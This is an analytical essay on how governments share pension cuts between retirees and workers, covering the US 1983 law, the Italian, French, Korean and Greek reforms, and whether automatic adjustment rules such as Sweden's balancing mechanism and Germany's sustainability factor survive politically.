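The American scheme had paid out more than it collected since 1975, and without a new law it could not have paid pensions on time from July 1983. Officials projected a shortfall of 2.09% of taxable wages over the next 75 years, partly because they now expected fewer births. Reagan and the leaders of both chambers of Congress chose a 15-member commission, and 12 members endorsed a joint plan. The table gives the official estimates, as reported by Svahn and Ross, of what the main parts of the final law would raise or save.

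| | 1983–89, $ billion | 75 years, % of taxable wages |
|---|---|---|
| Paying yearly increases six months later | 39.4 | 0.30 |
| Taxing the pensions of better-off retirees | 26.6 | 0.61 |
| Higher contributions from employees and employers | 39.4 | 0.03 |
| Higher contributions from the self-employed | 18.5 | 0.19 |
| Bringing more workers into the scheme and keeping them there | 25.0 | 0.44 |
| Raising the full pension age from 65 to 67 | 0 | 0.71 |
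| Whole law, including smaller measures | 166.2 | 2.09 |

Retirees bore about 40% of the adjustment up to 1989, and higher contribution rates covered 35%. Most of the rate increases were already scheduled to take effect by 1990. Congress only brought them forward, so they add little revenue over 75 years.

The later pension age accounts for none of the savings in the first column and a third of those in the second. It began with people born in 1938, who turned 45 the year the law passed, and applies in full to those who turned 23 that year and everyone younger. Eight of the commission's members had recommended a later pension age to close the remaining gap, while five preferred higher contributions from 2010. Neither option would have cost people already retired in 1983 anything.

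### Italy in 1995 and 2011

Italy separated protected from unprotected workers much more sharply. In 1995 it had an ageing population and an expensive pension scheme, and it was recovering from a currency crisis while trying to qualify for the euro. Under the old formula, workers earned a pension of about 2% of recent wages for each year of contributions, or about 70% after 35 years.

The new formula gives each worker a notional account, which records contributions but holds no money. Each year the state credits the account with 33% of her wage and, as the OECD notes, increases the balance in line with national income. When she retires, the state converts the balance into a pension, which is smaller the younger she is. If wages and national income grow at the same rate, 35 years of contributions produce a balance of 11.6 years' wages. At the new formula's original conversion rate, someone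 retiring at 57 with that balance received 4.72% of it a year, or 55% of her wage, compared with 70% under the old formula. Someone who retired at 65 after 40 years of contributions got about 80% under either formula, so the loss fell on people who retired early.

Workers with at least 18 years of contributions by the end of 1995 kept the old pension formula. Those with fewer kept it for the years they had already worked, but the new formula applied to later years. Anyone who started work from 1996 was entirely under the new formula. If two colleagues both planned to retire at 57 after 35 years, the 1995 rules would give 70% of her wage to the one who already had 18 years and 62% to the one who had 17.

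The protected group lost part of its exemption in December 2011. Investors were demanding very high interest on Italian government debt, and a new government under Mario Monti applied the new formula to every worker's contributions from January 2012 onward. It also raised the pension age for women employed by private firms from 60 in 2011 to over 66 in 2018. Some people who had agreed to leave their jobs expecting a pension were left with neither a wage nor a pension. Later governments exempted many of them. As an emergency measure, Monti's government also suspended indexation of all but smaller pensions for two years.

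Italy has since offered temporary ways to retire early. From 2019 to 2021, people could retire at 62 with 38 years of contributions. The 2026 budget did not renew two later early-retirement schemes, but the OECD notes that people who met the conditions in time can still use them. Italy has kept both the notional accounts and the higher standard pension age, and an Italian who started work in 2024 can expect a normal pension age of at least 70.

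### France's pension age

France passed its reform in April 2023, when unemployment was fairly low but official forecasts showed continuing pension deficits. The law raised the minimum pension age from 62 to 64, by three months for each successive year of birth, and brought forward an increase in the years of contributions needed for a full pension. Opponents wrote in an amendment in the Assemblée nationale that the law's real purpose was to save €18 billion a year.

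The increase in the minimum age started with people born in September 1961, who could otherwise have retired five months after the law passed. They had to wait three months longer, while people born in 1968 had to wait the full two years. Someone born in 1968 who lives to 87 will draw a pension for 23 years instead of 25, a loss of 8%, and will have to work or find other income for those two years. People who started work late and already had to work until 67 for a full pension lost nothing from the higher minimum age. The burden fell mostly on people who had started work young, although some of them could still use an exemption for long careers.

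Parliament partly suspended the increase in a law of 30 December 2025. Sébastien Lecornu's government had no majority and needed support from the Socialists, who wanted a suspension. The Senate rejected the budget and the National Assembly then passed it, according to the campaign group Attac Marseille (2026). The suspension runs until January 2028 to allow for the 2027 presidential election, according to *PLFSS pour 2026* by the law firm CMS.

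The minimum age stays at 62 years and nine months until then. OFCE (2026), an economic research institute, calculates that people born from 1964 to 1968 can retire three months earlier than under the 2023 timetable. Someone born in 1968 gets back three of the 24 months, and the minimum age is still 64 for people born in 1969 or later. A union federation, FNEM-FO, complained in *LFSS 2026 promulguée* (2026) that workers in the separate scheme for electricity and gas would not get even this reduction.

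According to the Assemblée nationale's record of the committee debate, one speaker said the draft suspension would cost €100 million in 2026 and €1.4 billion in 2027, and more once the government had corrected some omissions. The speaker objected to funding it partly through a lasting freeze on pensions, which would have made retirees pay for people in their early sixties to retire earlier. The final law did not include the freeze.

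### South Korea in 2025

South Korea acted much earlier. Its scheme has a large reserve fund, which official projections showed running out in the mid-2050s. But the OECD expects the country to age faster than almost any other.

In March 2025, South Korea's National Assembly voted to raise the pension contribution rate from 9% to 13%, by half a point a year from 2026 to 2033. It also set the pension for an average earner with 40 years of contributions at 43% of the average wage, instead of letting it fall to 40%, and gave parents more credit for time spent caring for children. The 43% rate applies only to pension rights earned from 2026 onwards, so the pensions of people who had already retired did not change.

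If wages stay constant, people contribute until they turn 60, and they draw a pension for 20 years, a worker who is 50 in 2026 contributes an extra 26% of one year's wage in total and gets back about 15% through a higher pension. A worker who is 20 that year contributes an extra 146% and gets back 60%. The net loss is 11% of a year's wage for the older worker and 86% for the younger. Employers pay half of employees' contributions, at least at first.

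This overstates the young worker's loss, because it compares the new law with an old promise that the scheme could not have kept at a 9% contribution rate. But the government estimates that the new law only delays the fund's depletion until the 2060s. Someone who is 20 in 2026 turns 65 in 2071, so her pension will probably depend on a further increase in contributions.

In 2024 the government proposed raising contribution rates faster for older workers, by one percentage point a year for people in their fifties and a quarter of a point for those in their twenties. The National Assembly chose the same timetable for everyone.

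### Losses that do not look like cuts

None of these four countries lowered the monthly amount of ordinary pensions already being paid. But a higher pension age and higher contributions don't affect people who have already retired, so indexation and taxes are a better test of whether governments spare retirees.

In January 1983, Reagan assured Congress that under the commission's plan "no one's payments will be reduced." That was true in cash terms, but the plan delayed pension increases by six months. At 4% inflation, this delay makes a pension worth about 2% less on average for as long as the retiree receives it. The estimated saving therefore grew from $3.2 billion in 1983 to $7.3 billion in 1989.

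The tax on pensions was even less visible to most retirees at first, because it applied only to single people with incomes above $25,000 and couples with incomes above $32,000. Congress did not link these thresholds to prices or wages, so inflation has made more retirees subject to the tax without another vote. Officials expected the tax to raise $2.6 billion in 1984 and $6.7 billion in 1989.

More recent budgets have used similar methods. According to the OECD, Austria raises pensions of up to €2,500 a month by a percentage and larger pensions by a fixed amount. If the percentage is 3% and the fixed amount is €75, a pension of €5,000 rises by only 1.5%. Belgium also gives a fixed amount for pensions above €5,182. The Slovak Republic introduced a yearly payment of an extra month's pension, then froze it for 2026 to 2028.

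Slovenia is gradually linking pensions more to prices and less to wages. If wages grow 1% a year faster than prices, a complete switch from wages to prices would leave a pension 1% lower than it would otherwise have been after one year, which hardly anyone would notice, and 18% lower after 20 years.

Austria and Belgium reduce the increases only for people with larger pensions, and the American tax initially did much the same. Changes to the pension formula usually take decades to have their full effect. Belgium will calculate civil servants' pensions from 45 years of pay instead of the best ten, but not fully until 2062. Czechia will not reach a pension age of 67 until 2056. Governments do take money from current retirees, but mostly from the better-off and through small or delayed losses. People who are still working bear the largest changes to the formula and the pension age.

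### Pension ages that came back down

Canada decided in 2012 to raise the age for its tax-funded basic pension from 65 to 67, starting in 2023. A new government cancelled the increase in 2016. In 2013, Poland began raising its pension age to 67, from 65 for men and 60 for women, but it returned to the old ages in October 2017. Croatia abandoned its move to 67 in 2019, after unions collected signatures for a referendum.

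The table shows how old the people affected were in the year each law passed.

| | First people affected | First people fully affected | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1983 | 45 | 23 | In force |
| Canada, 2012 | 54 | 50 | Cancelled before it began |
| Poland, 2012, men | 64 | 59 | Reversed in 2017 |
| Poland, 2012, women | 59 | 39 | Reversed in 2017 |
| France, 2023 | 62 | 55 | Partly suspended |

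The American increase was the only one that survived intact and the only one that started with the youngest people. With so few cases, this could be chance, and long notice gives opponents more elections at which to cancel an increase. The American increase may also have survived because American law is hard to change, an argument Bohn made about repealing the pension itself.

Even the 1983 law has been partly repealed. It had reduced pensions for people who also had a pension from a job outside the scheme. The Congress elected in 2022 repealed that reduction and another rule of this kind, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security*. But the 1983 reduction accounted for only 0.04% of taxable wages over 75 years, compared with 0.71% for the later pension age.

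Restoring a lower pension age does not always protect people from the loss. Poland, like Italy, bases pensions on notional accounts. A woman who starts work at 27 and lives to 85 would spread 40 years of contributions over 18 years of retirement if she retired at 67, but 33 years of contributions over 25 if she retired at 60. If we ignore growth in her account, retiring at 60 would make her monthly pension about 40% lower. She can still work longer, but if many women do not, a future government may have to choose between leaving pensioners poor and spending more.

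A worker therefore cannot treat a pension reform as final. Some reforms, such as Italy's, leave later governments with more cuts to make, and governments reverse others before they take full effect. But reversals remain less common than increases in the pension age. More than half of OECD countries have laws that will raise the normal pension age, and according to the OECD, Czechia and Slovenia both decided on new increases between September 2023 and September 2025.

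### Do governments respond to ageing or to recessions?

Beetsma, Klaassen and colleagues collected changes to pension law in OECD countries from 1970 to 2017 for *What drives pension reforms in the OECD?* (2020). They recorded each change in the year it became law, which may be decades before it takes effect. Beetsma and Romp used the data in *OECD Pension Reform* (2021) to test whether governments reform pensions when their populations age or when their economies are weak.

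The data cover 23 countries from 1970 to 2017, or 1,104 country-years. Governments passed at least one pension cut in 235 of these and made pensions more generous without any cuts in 223. A year with both cuts and increases counts as a year with cuts, because governments often add small increases to a large cut to win support. The share of country-years with cuts rose from 9% in 1970–1993 to 34% in 1994–2017.

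The table shows how much each factor changed the chance that a country would pass a cut in a given year.

| | Change in the chance of a cut, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Economic growth one point lower | +1.5 |
| Unemployment one point higher | +1.5 |
| Budget deficit higher by 1% of national income | +0.9 |
| Average projected dependency ratio across the OECD one point higher | +0.8 |
| Country's own projection one point further above that average | No clear effect |

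Here the projected ratio is the number of people aged 65 and over expected in 25 years for every 100 people aged 15 to 64. In a recession that lowers growth by five percentage points, raises unemployment by three and adds 4% of national income to the deficit, the chance of a cut rises by about 16 points, which is large compared with the average chance of 21%. Ageing would have to raise the OECD-wide projected ratio by 20 points to have the same effect.

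An earlier version, *What Drives Pension Reform Measures in the OECD?* (2017), reported that ageing had no effect on any type of reform. The later papers find that ageing affects the general trend in reform but not the timing within a country. The effect on the trend is uncertain, because anything else that grew steadily in all the countries, such as pressure from international organisations, could produce the same trend.

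Beetsma and Romp also tested whether a cut becomes more likely when a country's projection worsens after its last reform. Each point of worsening raised the chance of a cut by 1.6 points, which was only just statistically significant. They call this effect very minor, but per point it is as large as the effect of unemployment. The data do not measure the size of a reform, so a small change in eligibility counts as much as a new formula.

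Beetsma and Romp explain the timing of reforms with a model in which any change to pensions carries a fixed political penalty *K*. Let *F* be what the government would gain this year by moving to its preferred pension, and *π* the value it puts on next year relative to this year, which is lower if it may lose office. They prove that the government waits if *F* is no more than (1 − *π*)*K* and changes pensions if *F* is more than (1 + *π*)*K*. Forecasts of ageing can affect the decision only when *F* is between these two values.

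They argue that ageing adds little to *F* in any one year, and that a recession or boom will usually push the government into action first. It can then adjust for the ageing that has built up. However, if *π* is 0.8, forecasts can matter across a very wide range, from 0.2*K* to 1.8*K*, so the proof alone does not explain why governments ignore them.

The model correctly classified an average of 33.5 out of 47 years per country, but Beetsma and Romp chose its costs separately for each country to get the best match. They also counted a prediction as correct if the reform came a year later than predicted. Predicting no reform every year would have been correct for an average of at least 27.5 years.

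The model fits the Netherlands' 2012 reform but not the changes that followed. After decades of debate, Dutch politicians agreed within a few weeks in 2012 on a timetable for raising the pension age, VoxEU reports. They changed the timetable in 2015, 2019 and 2020. Romp (2025) acknowledges in *Pension reforms* that a fixed cost does not explain linked reforms like these or Italy's.

The American reform and both Italian ones followed financial trouble. France had persistent deficits but no recession when it reformed its pensions in 2023. Korea acted on a forecast, about 30 years before its fund was due to run out, but such cases may be unusual.

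### Votes, costs and reciprocity

The reversals fit Browning's argument about voters close to retirement better than the idea that retirees decide pension policy. A lower pension age does nothing for people who have already retired, but it helps those in their fifties and early sixties, who are numerous and have little time to change their plans. The French suspension helped this group, and in Canada and Poland the reversal followed an election that changed the government.

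The number of cuts rose almost fourfold as electorates aged. If older voters had only gained more power over pensions, cuts should have become harder to pass. Long phase-ins can reconcile the rise in cuts with older voters' greater power, because a voter of 60 may accept a cut that affects only people under 45. In that case, the median-voter account explains who bears the loss, but not why the majority wants a cut. Governments may also spare people near retirement, whether or not those people have the deciding vote, because they consider it unfair to change the rules when it is too late for those affected to save more.

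Cost better explains why governments cut pensions. They cut more often when tax revenue is weak, and the American and Italian governments acted when they were short of money. However, theories that stress cost also imply that faster-ageing countries should cut more, and the dataset shows no clear sign of this. The OECD expects the dependency ratio to rise by more than 25 points by 2050 in both Italy and Poland, yet both countries made it easier to retire early. Governments seem to respond much more to current costs than to those their successors will face.

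Reciprocity could explain why reformers usually protect rights that people have already earned. Italy kept the old formula for contributions made before 1996, and Korea applied its new pension rate only to contributions made after its reform. Workers who had supported earlier retirees therefore got what they had been promised in return. When Reagan signed the 1983 Social Security law, he told younger Americans that they too had "a pact with the future."

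Yet an Italian who started work in 1996 pays for other people's pensions under the old formula but will never receive a pension under that formula. If workers had strictly followed the rule in Hammond's game and regarded this as a default, they would have voted to stop paying. This did not happen in any of the four countries. Workers may have accepted the change as a fair response to ageing, or expected to do worse without any pension. The law also compels them to contribute, so the reforms alone cannot show how many would have supported keeping the scheme in a direct vote.

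## Do automatic adjustment rules survive elections?

Governments can change pension law each time the support ratio moves, or they can pass one law containing an automatic adjustment rule, a formula that changes pensions, contributions or the pension age whenever a measured quantity such as life expectancy changes. A fixed timetable like Czechia's is not automatic in this sense because it goes ahead whatever happens to the population.

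About two-thirds of OECD countries had at least one automatic adjustment rule in 2021, according to a review by De Tavernier and Boulhol. The oldest rules protected retirees. Denmark linked pensions to prices in 1933, and most other rich countries followed after the Second World War, so retirees no longer had to wait for parliament to make up for inflation. Most newer rules limit spending.

### Why bind a successor?

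A later parliament can repeal an adjustment formula like any other law, but the formula changes what happens if parliament does nothing. A pension cut goes ahead unless a majority votes to stop it, whereas without the formula pensions would keep their old terms until a majority voted for a cut. Politicians who want to stop the cut also have to explain where the money will come from.

In Beetsma and Romp's model, a fixed political penalty discourages pension cuts when there is no rule and discourages cancelling automatic cuts once a rule is in place. If they are right, a rule should survive as long as each adjustment costs people little, and fail when one adjustment is so large that cancelling it is worth the penalty.

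In the reciprocity account, workers have to tell a default from a fair sharing of the cost of ageing. An automatic rule could also help them do this, because a smaller pension is not a default if it follows from a formula everyone knew in advance. This works only if governments mostly leave the formula alone.

### Sweden's balancing mechanism

Sweden, like Italy, uses notional accounts. It credits them with the growth of the average wage, while Latvia and Poland credit theirs with the growth of total wages, which slows when the workforce shrinks. If the average wage grows by 2% a year while the number of workers falls by 1%, Sweden's contributions grow by about 1% but its pension promises grow by 2%. Sweden also fixed the contribution rate, so it could not close such a gap by charging workers more. Parliament passed most of the reform in 1998 and, according to *The new Swedish pension system*,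 added a balancing mechanism in May 2001.

Each year the Swedish Pensions Agency calculates

balance ratio = (contribution asset + buffer fund) / pension liability.

The contribution asset is an estimate of how much pension debt the flow of contributions can support. The buffer fund is the scheme's reserve, and the liability is everything the scheme owes to workers and retirees. If the ratio is below 1, the scheme uses it to reduce both the growth of workers' accounts and the yearly change in pensions. With average wage growth of *g*, pensions change by a factor of

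(1 + *g*) / 1.016 × balance ratio.

The division by 1.016 is there because retirees receive 1.6% of yearly growth in advance, as a higher starting pension.

At the end of 2008, after share prices had collapsed, Sweden's pension scheme had assets of 7,184 billion kronor and liabilities of 7,428 billion, a ratio of 0.9672. Pensions were already due to fall by 1.3% in 2010 because wages had barely grown. The Center for Retirement Research (2009) put the total cut under the original rule at 4.6%.

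The table follows a monthly pension of 10,000 kronor through that cut and a hypothetical recovery. If assets later exceed liabilities, the rule raises pensions faster than usual, but only up to the level they would have reached without the brake (Settergren 2019, *Comments on automatic balancing mechanism in Swedish earnings related pension system*).

| | Wage growth | Balance ratio | Pension without the brake | Pension with the brake |
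|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.3% | 0.9672 | 9,872 | 9,548 |
| Year 2 | 3% | 1.02 | 10,008 | 9,873 |
| Year 3 | 3% | 1.02 | 10,146 | 10,146 |

The monthly pension fully recovers by the third year, but the retiree never gets back the roughly 5,500 kronor she missed in the first two. If she dies in the second year, she never receives the restored pension. A worker whose account shrank for two years loses nothing if it recovers before she retires.

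Before the original rule could cut pensions for the first time, the government changed it to reduce the initial effect, although the Center for Retirement Research (2011) pointed out that a slower adjustment meant more adjustment later. Pensions still fell in both 2010 and 2011. They became an issue in the 2010 election campaign, and taxes on pensioners came down as a result, according to the Pensions Agency's annual report, *Orange Report 2010* (Pensionsmyndigheten 2011).

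A tax cut can completely hide a pension cut. Someone who pays 25% tax on a pension of 10,000 kronor keeps 7,500. If her pension were cut to 9,548 kronor, she would still keep 7,500 if her tax rate fell to about 21.5%. The pension scheme still saves money, but the cost moves to the general budget, a shift that notional accounts were supposed to prevent.

The catch-up worked as planned. The balance ratio for 2013 was 1.0198, which the Swedish Pensions Agency reported would add 1.98% to indexation. Since 2017 the scheme has spread each correction over three years, so a required cut of 1% lowers indexation by about a third of a percentage point each year.

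### Germany's sustainability factor

Germany passed a rule in 1997 that would have adjusted pensions for half of the growth in life expectancy, but a new government withdrew it a year later. Its replacement, the sustainability factor, dates from 2004.

A German worker on the average wage earns one pension point a year, and her pension is her points multiplied by a point value that changes every July. The point value rises with wages, but the sustainability factor lowers it by 0.25% when the number of pensioners per contributor rises by 1%, and the formula also lowers it when the contribution rate goes up.

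Suppose the scheme gets no tax money and starts from today's contribution rate of 18.6%. If the number of pensioners per contributor rises by 1%, the two deductions together lower the pension by about 0.4% relative to wages, and the contribution rate has to rise by about 0.6% of its current level to cover the rest. Under Musgrave's rule, which keeps pensions in line with take-home pay, the pension would fall by only about 0.2%. The German formula therefore puts roughly twice as much of the cost of ageing on retirees as Musgrave's rule does.

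German law does not allow the point value to fall in cash terms. This ban prevented cuts in 2005, 2006 and 2010. Smaller increases in the following years made up for the missed cuts until 2013.

In 2018 parliament guaranteed that until 2025 a standard pension after 45 years of contributions would be at least 48% of the average wage, on a measure that ignores income tax. It also capped the contribution rate at 20% for the same period. A pension package passed in 2025 extended the 48% guarantee to 2031. The sustainability factor has no practical effect while the guarantee applies, so parliament has in effect switched it off for most of the period from about 2025 to 2035, when *De Tavernier and Boulhol* expected ageing to strain the scheme most.

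Little money was at stake in any one year. *Rente* (2026), an article on a German benefits-advice site, calculates that the factor would have lowered the 2026 increase of 4.24% by about 0.2 percentage points, or €2.40 a month on a pension of €1,200. A reduction of that size every year for 20 years would make a pension about 4% smaller.

Under current law, both deductions return in 2032. The labour ministry's *Stabilität und Gerechtigkeit in der Rente auch in Zukunft* (BMAS, 2026) projects that without further reform the pension level will fall to 46.1% by 2050 and the contribution rate will rise above 21%. In June 2026, a government commission recommended bringing back the factor. Deutschlandfunk's *Die Vorschläge der Rentenkommission im Überblick* (2026) reports that it also proposed a compulsory funded pension and linking the pension age to life expectancy, which by the commission's calculations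 would raise the age to 67.5 in 2041 and 68 in 2051.

The ministry's draft law of 27 November 2026 is gentler. According to *Neuer Rentenentwurf* (2026), it keeps the pension age at 67 for people born from 1964 to 1967 and starts the link with those born in 1968, though some of them also keep 67. *Rentenreform der Merz-Regierung* (2026) notes that the commission wanted to abolish unreduced early retirement after 45 years of work, while the draft keeps it on stricter conditions. The ministry expected the cabinet to approve the plans in December, but on 30 November the government would not confirm a date. The plans are not yet law, and the Bundestag was due to vote in early 2027.

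Germany's record so far mostly fits Sinn and Uebelmesser's forecast that the window for pension reform would close in the mid-2010s. Parliament passed the sustainability factor before then and overrode it afterwards. If the 2026 draft passes, it would be weak evidence against the forecast, because the median German voter, probably born in the early 1970s, would have to work only about half a year longer.

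### Spain and Japan

Spain's 2013 index raised pensions each year by the difference between growth in the scheme's contributions and growth in its spending, with a minimum increase of 0.25%. Pensions rose by this minimum every year from 2014 to 2017, and projections showed the same for years to come. At 2% inflation, ten years of 0.25% increases would cut a pension's purchasing power by 16%.

Spanish retirees protested when they lost purchasing power in 2017 and 2018. A new government took office in 2018, parliament went back to raising pensions with prices, and in 2019 it suspended the index. A second rule from 2013 would have lowered new pensions from 2019 as life expectancy rose, but Spain suspended it before it affected anyone. In 2021 De Tavernier and Boulhol listed Spain among the countries with no automatic adjustment rule.

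Japan's 2004 rule is similar in purpose but much slower. It takes the yearly change in the number of contributors, subtracts 0.3 points for longer lives and, if the result is negative, adds it to indexation. If the number of contributors falls by 0.6%, the correction is −0.9 points, so pensions rise by 1.1% when inflation is 2%. When inflation is 0.5%, pensions stay the same because the correction cannot reduce them in cash terms. When prices fall, pensions fall with them, but the correction does not apply.

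Japan had so little inflation that the correction was not applied until 2015, 11 years after it became law. In 2018 the government strengthened the rule by carrying missed corrections over to later years. It can suspend the correction if a standard pension is likely to fall below 50% of wages. Japan still had the rule in 2025, according to the OECD, but the rule survived its first decade partly because it had not yet been applied.

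Funded pensions had similar trouble in the Netherlands. Occupational funds there had to cut pensions if their assets stayed below 104.2% of what they owed for more than five years. Several did so after the 2008 crisis. The resulting anger led the government, unions and employers to agree in 2019 to replace these pensions with individual funded accounts. In the meantime, the government lowered the threshold to 90%.

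### Pension ages linked to life expectancy

Denmark links its pension age to life expectancy and aims for a retirement of 14.5 years, so the pension age is roughly the age a 60-year-old can expect to reach, minus 14.5. Italy and Slovakia also chose to raise the pension age by a full year for each extra year of life expectancy. Under such a link, retirement stays the same length while working lives keep growing. If someone with 42 years of work and 21 of retirement gained three years of life, she would work for all three. If two-thirds of the gain went to work instead, she would have 44 years of work and 22 of retirement, the same ratio as before. This split is fair between generations, but it does not make up for low birth rates.

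**Denmark** links its pension age to life expectancy, but parliament must approve each increase 15 years before it takes effect. In 2025 parliament approved a pension age of 70 for people born from 1971, according to Biznis Kurir's *Rođeni 1971. godine u penziju mogu tek 2041*. The link caused a dispute in the 2026 coalition talks, but in August the four governing parties and two opposition parties reaffirmed it, according to B.T.'s *Regeringen og blå partier genbekræfter forlig om pensionsalder* (2026).

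Three months later the government kept the link but softened its effect on the first people to face a pension age of 68. The minimum age for an early pension for people with long careers was about to rise from 64 to 65. In the 2027 budget deal, the government and two left-wing parties kept it at 64 for people born from 1963 to 1965, who can now draw that pension for four years instead of three, according to Jyllands-Posten's *Finanslov giver flere penge til folkepensionister og folk på Arnepension* (2026).

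The Netherlands had legislated a full link between the pension age and life expectancy from 2025, but a 2019 agreement replaced it with a two-thirds link before it took effect. The OECD calculates that the normal pension age for Dutch people who started work in 2024 will still be 70 or more under current law.

**Italy** still links its pension age to life expectancy, raising it every two years by up to three months without a vote. Governments have worked around the link with the temporary early-retirement schemes described in the previous section. Another rule required the rates that convert notional accounts into pensions to be updated for the first time in 2005, ten years after the reform. Life expectancy had risen over that decade, so the update would have cut the rates sharply, and the government postponed it until 2010.

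Slovakia legislated a link between its pension age and life expectancy in 2012 and began using it in 2017. In 2019, under political pressure, the party that had introduced the link capped the pension age at 64 and abolished the link from 2020. Parliament removed the cap in December 2020, and the labour ministry drafted a proposal to restore the link. The OECD reports that Slovakia has more recently linked the conditions for early retirement to life expectancy.

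Sweden's link between pension age and life expectancy is the newest. It raised the age for the guaranteed minimum pension from 66 to 67 in January 2026, while unemployment was high. Arbetet's *Ny pensionsålder slår hårdast mot kvinnor* (2026) reports that the head of the metalworkers' union called the increase an enormous betrayal of Sweden's workers. The increase still took effect on schedule.

### How many worked as written?

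The table covers 12 rules for public pensions in these countries.

| Rule | Applied as written at first? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, balancing mechanism | No, softened before the 2010 cut | Still in force, with smaller steps |
| Sweden, pension age | Yes, from 2026 | No change yet |
| Germany, 1997 factor | No, withdrawn before use | Replaced in 2004 |
| Germany, sustainability factor | Yes, with its ban on cash cuts | Overridden until 2031 |
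| Spain, index for pensions in payment | Yes, at its minimum increase | Overridden in 2018, then suspended |
| Spain, factor for new pensions | No, suspended before use | Not in force in 2021 |
| Japan, correction to indexation | Yes, from 2015 | Strengthened in 2018 |
| Italy, conversion rates | No, first update postponed | Later updates more frequent |
| Italy, pension age | Yes | Early-retirement schemes added |
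| Netherlands, pension age | No, softened before it began | Two-thirds link in force |
| Slovakia, pension age | Yes, from 2017 | Abolished from 2020 |
| Denmark, pension age | Yes, parliament approved increases | Early retirement eased |

Governments at first applied seven of the 12 rules as written. They later overrode or abolished three of the seven and created ways to avoid two more, which leaves only Japan's correction and Sweden's new pension age. But at least eight of the 12 were still in law in 2025 or 2026, counting Germany's, which is due to apply again in 2032.

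The count probably makes adjustment rules look less durable than they are, because rules that cause a political fight attract more attention. Finland's rule has quietly reduced new pensions as life expectancy has risen, and the reduction had reached 4.3% by 2021.

### A new default, or a promise to cut later?

Sweden provides the best evidence that a rule matters even when a government amends it. Retirees lost cash income in 2010, an election year, and again in 2011, whereas none of the four governments in the previous section lowered the monthly amount of ordinary pensions. Swedish politicians did not have to vote for the cut because the rule made it automatically, and they voted only to make it smaller. The Dutch link is further evidence, since the amended version still raises the pension age by about two years between 2021 and 2050.

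The view that rules last only until they would reduce pensions fits Spain, where both 2013 rules were abandoned or suspended within six years. It also fits Germany, which overrode a rule that would have cost retirees €2.40 a month. Beetsma and Romp's fixed penalty would explain why governments intervened when Sweden faced a 4.6% cut and Italy faced a decade's worth of adjustment at once, but it does not explain why Germany intervened over such a small cut. German politicians seem to have been responding to the prospect of many small cuts in a row, and making each adjustment smaller would not remove that prospect.

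Someone also has to pay when a government overrides a rule. The German contribution rate is due to rise from 18.6% to 19.9% by 2028, partly because the guarantee keeps pensions higher than the formula would. A German worker who is 45 in 2026 will pay the higher rate for years but, under current law, will retire long after the guarantee has ended.

Political agreement may explain more than the formulas do. Sweden's main parties designed the reform together, and Danish parties on both sides have kept renewing a 2006 deal. Spain passed its index without broad support, and Germany's 1997 factor did not outlast the government that introduced it. Parties that agree on how to share the cost of ageing might have made similar cuts without a rule, so the survival of the Swedish and Danish rules does not prove that they caused the cuts. The timing of the Swedish cut is harder to explain this way, because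 few governments would choose to cut pensions in an election year.

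## Can the pensions of people already retired be cut?

Sweden's formula lowered pensions already being paid by a few per cent and later restored them. Between 2010 and 2013, Greece cut some retirees' pensions by more than 40% without a formula. When governments ran short of money, courts in several countries had to decide how much of a promised pension the law protects.

### Greece after 2010

In 2010 Greece could no longer borrow affordably from investors, so it took emergency loans from euro-area governments and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which required it to cut its deficit. *Reforming the Greek Pension System* (Kangur, Kalavrezou and Kim, 2021), an IMF working paper, estimates that pension payments exceeded contributions by 7.3% of national income that year. A reform in July 2010 lowered future pensions but protected people near retirement, many of whom hurried to retire on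 the old terms.

Meanwhile, employment fell by 19% between 2009 and 2015, so the number of workers per retiree would have fallen by 19% even if the number of retirees had not changed. At the average OECD pace since 2000, ageing would take about 13 years to reduce the ratio by that much.

The Greek government cut the pensions of people already retired ten times between 2010 and mid-2013, after promising that pensions were safe for a generation. Its lenders had fixed the size of their loans, so it had to make up any shortfall within the year. Pensions were its largest expense, and the economist Tinios notes that retirees' protests disrupt less than those of people still working.

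Greek retirees used to receive 14 monthly payments a year. The government first replaced the two extra payments with smaller flat sums and then abolished them. It also made progressively deeper cuts to larger pensions, mainly those above €1,300 a month. The table gives Tinios's estimates of the total change in gross pensions from 2010 to February 2013.

| Scheme | Monthly pension in April 2010 | Total change |
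|---|---|---|
| Farmers | €340 | +8.8% |
| Private sector | €700 | −14.3% |
| Private sector | €1,000 | −16.9% |
| Private sector | €1,500 | −20.9% |
| Private sector | €2,000 | −29.4% |
| Private sector | €2,500 | −40.6% |
| Private sector | €3,500 | −44.2% |
| Civil service | €1,250 | −19.9% |
| Civil service | €2,500 | −34.4% |
| Civil service | €3,750 | −48.0% |

A retiree on €700 lost only two of her 14 payments. A pension of €3,500 fell from five times hers to 3.3 times. In.gr's *Hundreds of retirees protest pension cuts, will lose 3-4 monthly cheques* (2018) described total losses of 40% as "not uncommon". By Tinios's figures, however, only private-sector retirees whose pensions had been around €2,500 or more had lost that much by 2013, and about two-thirds of retirees drew minimum pensions.

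Tinios objects that many larger pensions reflected long careers and high contributions, while some small ones went to people who had avoided contributing. Protecting poorer retirees therefore came partly at the expense of those who had paid in most. The government never explained how it chose the cuts and never published their combined effect. Tinios argues that if a government can cut an 85-year-old's pension without warning or justification, younger workers have good reason to avoid contributing.

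Yet workers lost even more than retirees. According to Kangur and colleagues, the average pension fell by about 8% between 2010 and 2015, while wages fell by more than 20% and national income by about 25%. The average pension fell by less than most of the pensions in the table because it includes farmers and people who retired during the crisis. Total pension spending rose from 14.8% to 17.7% of national income.

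The poverty rate among retirees fell by more than nine percentage points to 9.7% at the end of 2016, whereas the rate for working-age people had reached 23.5% a year earlier. These rates count people with less than 60% of the median income, so the rate for retirees fell partly because the median fell. Still, Musgrave's rule, which keeps pensions in line with take-home pay, would have cut the average pension by much more than 8%.

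### What the Greek courts gave back

Some of the first retirees to win in court belonged to small, well-connected groups. According to To Vima (2014), Greece's Court of Auditors struck down retroactive cuts for uniformed officers, academics and health-service directors in 2014. It also struck down cuts for retired judges and prosecutors, a case in which judges were ruling on their own profession's pensions. Greek Reporter estimated that this ruling would cost the state more than €150 million.

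The main ruling came in June 2015 from the Council of State, Greece's highest administrative court, and affected about 800,000 people with pensions above €1,000 a month (To Vima, 2015). As *Judicial Review of Pension Cuts* explains, the court upheld the cuts of 2010 and 2011 because the state had then been in immediate danger of financial collapse. It struck down the 2012 cuts because that danger had passed and the government should have had time for a proper study.

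Such a study would have had to show that the cuts were necessary and how they, combined with earlier cuts and tax rises, affected retirees' living standards. The court also objected that the government had singled out some retirees and had not properly considered alternatives, but it did not rule out all pension cuts.

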